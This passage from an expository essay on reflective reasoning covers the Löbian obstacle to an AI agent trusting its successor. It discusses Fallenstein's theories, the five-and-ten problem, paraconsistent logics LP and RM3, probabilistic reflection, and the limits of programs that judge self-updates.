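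Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, which is enough for Tₙ to prove that every Π₁ theorem of Tₙ₊₁ is true. If Tₙ₊₁ proved a false Π₁ sentence, some number would be a counterexample. Tₙ₊₁ could verify this by calculation, so it would also prove the sentence's negation and be inconsistent. An agent can therefore approve its successor if the goal is Π₁ and the successor's actions are simple enough to describe. The theories also lose little strength, since from some point on they all have the same proof-theoretic ordinal.

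Fallenstein's argument assumes that the successor's theory is consistent, an assumption LP drops. If a parent knows that its successor's theory is inconsistent, it cannot infer that a Π₁ sentence is true because the successor proved it, since the successor may have proved the negation too. The construction does not cover the goal of pressing a button at some time, which is not Π₁.

### Actions the agent will not take

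To choose between actions, an agent has to consider what would happen if it took each of them, including those it will end up rejecting. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) count such reasoning about oneself among the obstacles for agents that are part of their environment. If a is f, then a ⊃ G, a ⇒ G and a → G all have the value t, whatever G is. So for an action the agent certainly will not take, all three conditionals make it true both that the action would achieve the goal and that it would not.

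In the five-and-ten problem, an agent may take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar note. Let X be the sentence "if I take the five, I get five dollars, and if I take the ten, I get nothing". An agent that found a proof of X would take the five. X would then be true, since the second conditional has a false antecedent. If the agent searches for proofs in a suitable order, it can prove all this about itself, and so prove that if X is provable, X is true (reflection for X). By Löb's theorem it then proves X, and takes the five.

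LP does not force this result, because Löb's theorem can fail there. But an LP reasoner can still infer "if I take the ten, I get nothing" from "I do not take the ten" by addition alone.

RM3 offers a little more protection against the bad conditional a → G, but only while the agent leaves open that a is a glut. In RM3, a → G does not follow from not-a, since a may have the value b while G has the value f. But if a is just false in every model of the agent's theory, then a → G holds in all of them and so follows from the theory. An agent with the constant F can also exclude an action by asserting a → F, and a → G then follows by transitivity, because F implies everything.

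The agent needs a conditional that it can evaluate by considering cases in which it acts differently. The many-worlds conditionals that satisfy modus ponens but not contraction could supply such cases, if we knew which worlds to include. Changing the truth table for "if" would not supply them, because a table's output depends only on the values that a and G actually have.

### Approaches without contradictions

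Several other proposals avoid Löb's theorem without tolerating contradictions. In Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the reasoner has an additional predicate, "assertible", and proves that whatever it can prove is assertible. If the arithmetic it starts from is sound, the system is consistent and proves no false sentence of arithmetic. It avoids Löb's theorem because its reflection schema uses "assertible" instead of "true".

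Probabilistic reflection, developed by Paul Christiano and others in 2013, lets an agent assign probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities and be right to within an arbitrarily small error. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, keeps all-or-nothing belief but changes its axioms. Löb's theorem holds for belief if the language has self-referential sentences and belief satisfies the counterparts of D1 to D3. Ahrenbach shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief then become inconsistent, and presents two combined logics that avoid this. The easiest condition to drop is probably the counterpart of D3, which says that if the agent believes something, it believes that it believes it. The other two conditions belong to every normal modal logic. An agent whose beliefs are the theorems of Peano arithmetic cannot drop the D3 condition. Probabilistic reflection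 avoids this difficulty, but Christiano's logic is subject to the procrastination paradox.

Demski and colleagues replace proofs with expected utility. On their definition, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. In their simplest result, an agent starts by choosing a complete policy for what to do in every situation. If its expected utility depends only on its outward behaviour, it never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself. They find this unsatisfying because the agent makes all its decisions in one calculation, so no agent has to trust another. For an agent that decides one situation at a time, they must assume that its separate choices fit together well, and they admit that this comes close to assuming the trust they want to explain. A more refined version requires the agent to expect its later choice to be at least as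 good as any it could force now. According to the notes *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a small error in that expectation adds to the final error without growing.

In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that each modification of a system should carry its own proof. The parent then checks that proof and does not need the general principle that whatever its successor proves is true. This avoids Löb's theorem, but somebody has to check every step. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) still holds that the theorem prevents a system from fully certifying its successor, and accepts approximate trust over a limited period instead.

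*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no program can accept every genuine improvement to an agent and reject every other proposed update. For any program that judges updates, called a gate, one can write an update that runs the gate on its own code, performs badly if the gate accepts it, and performs well if the gate rejects it. This limit does not involve a theory's trust in itself, and it also applies to a gate that searches for proofs in LP or RM3, because that gate is still a program that has to halt with an answer. If we limit how long each test runs and how many updates the gate considers, a gate can find every improvement on a bounded score, but a series of accepted updates may raise that score each time while true performance falls.
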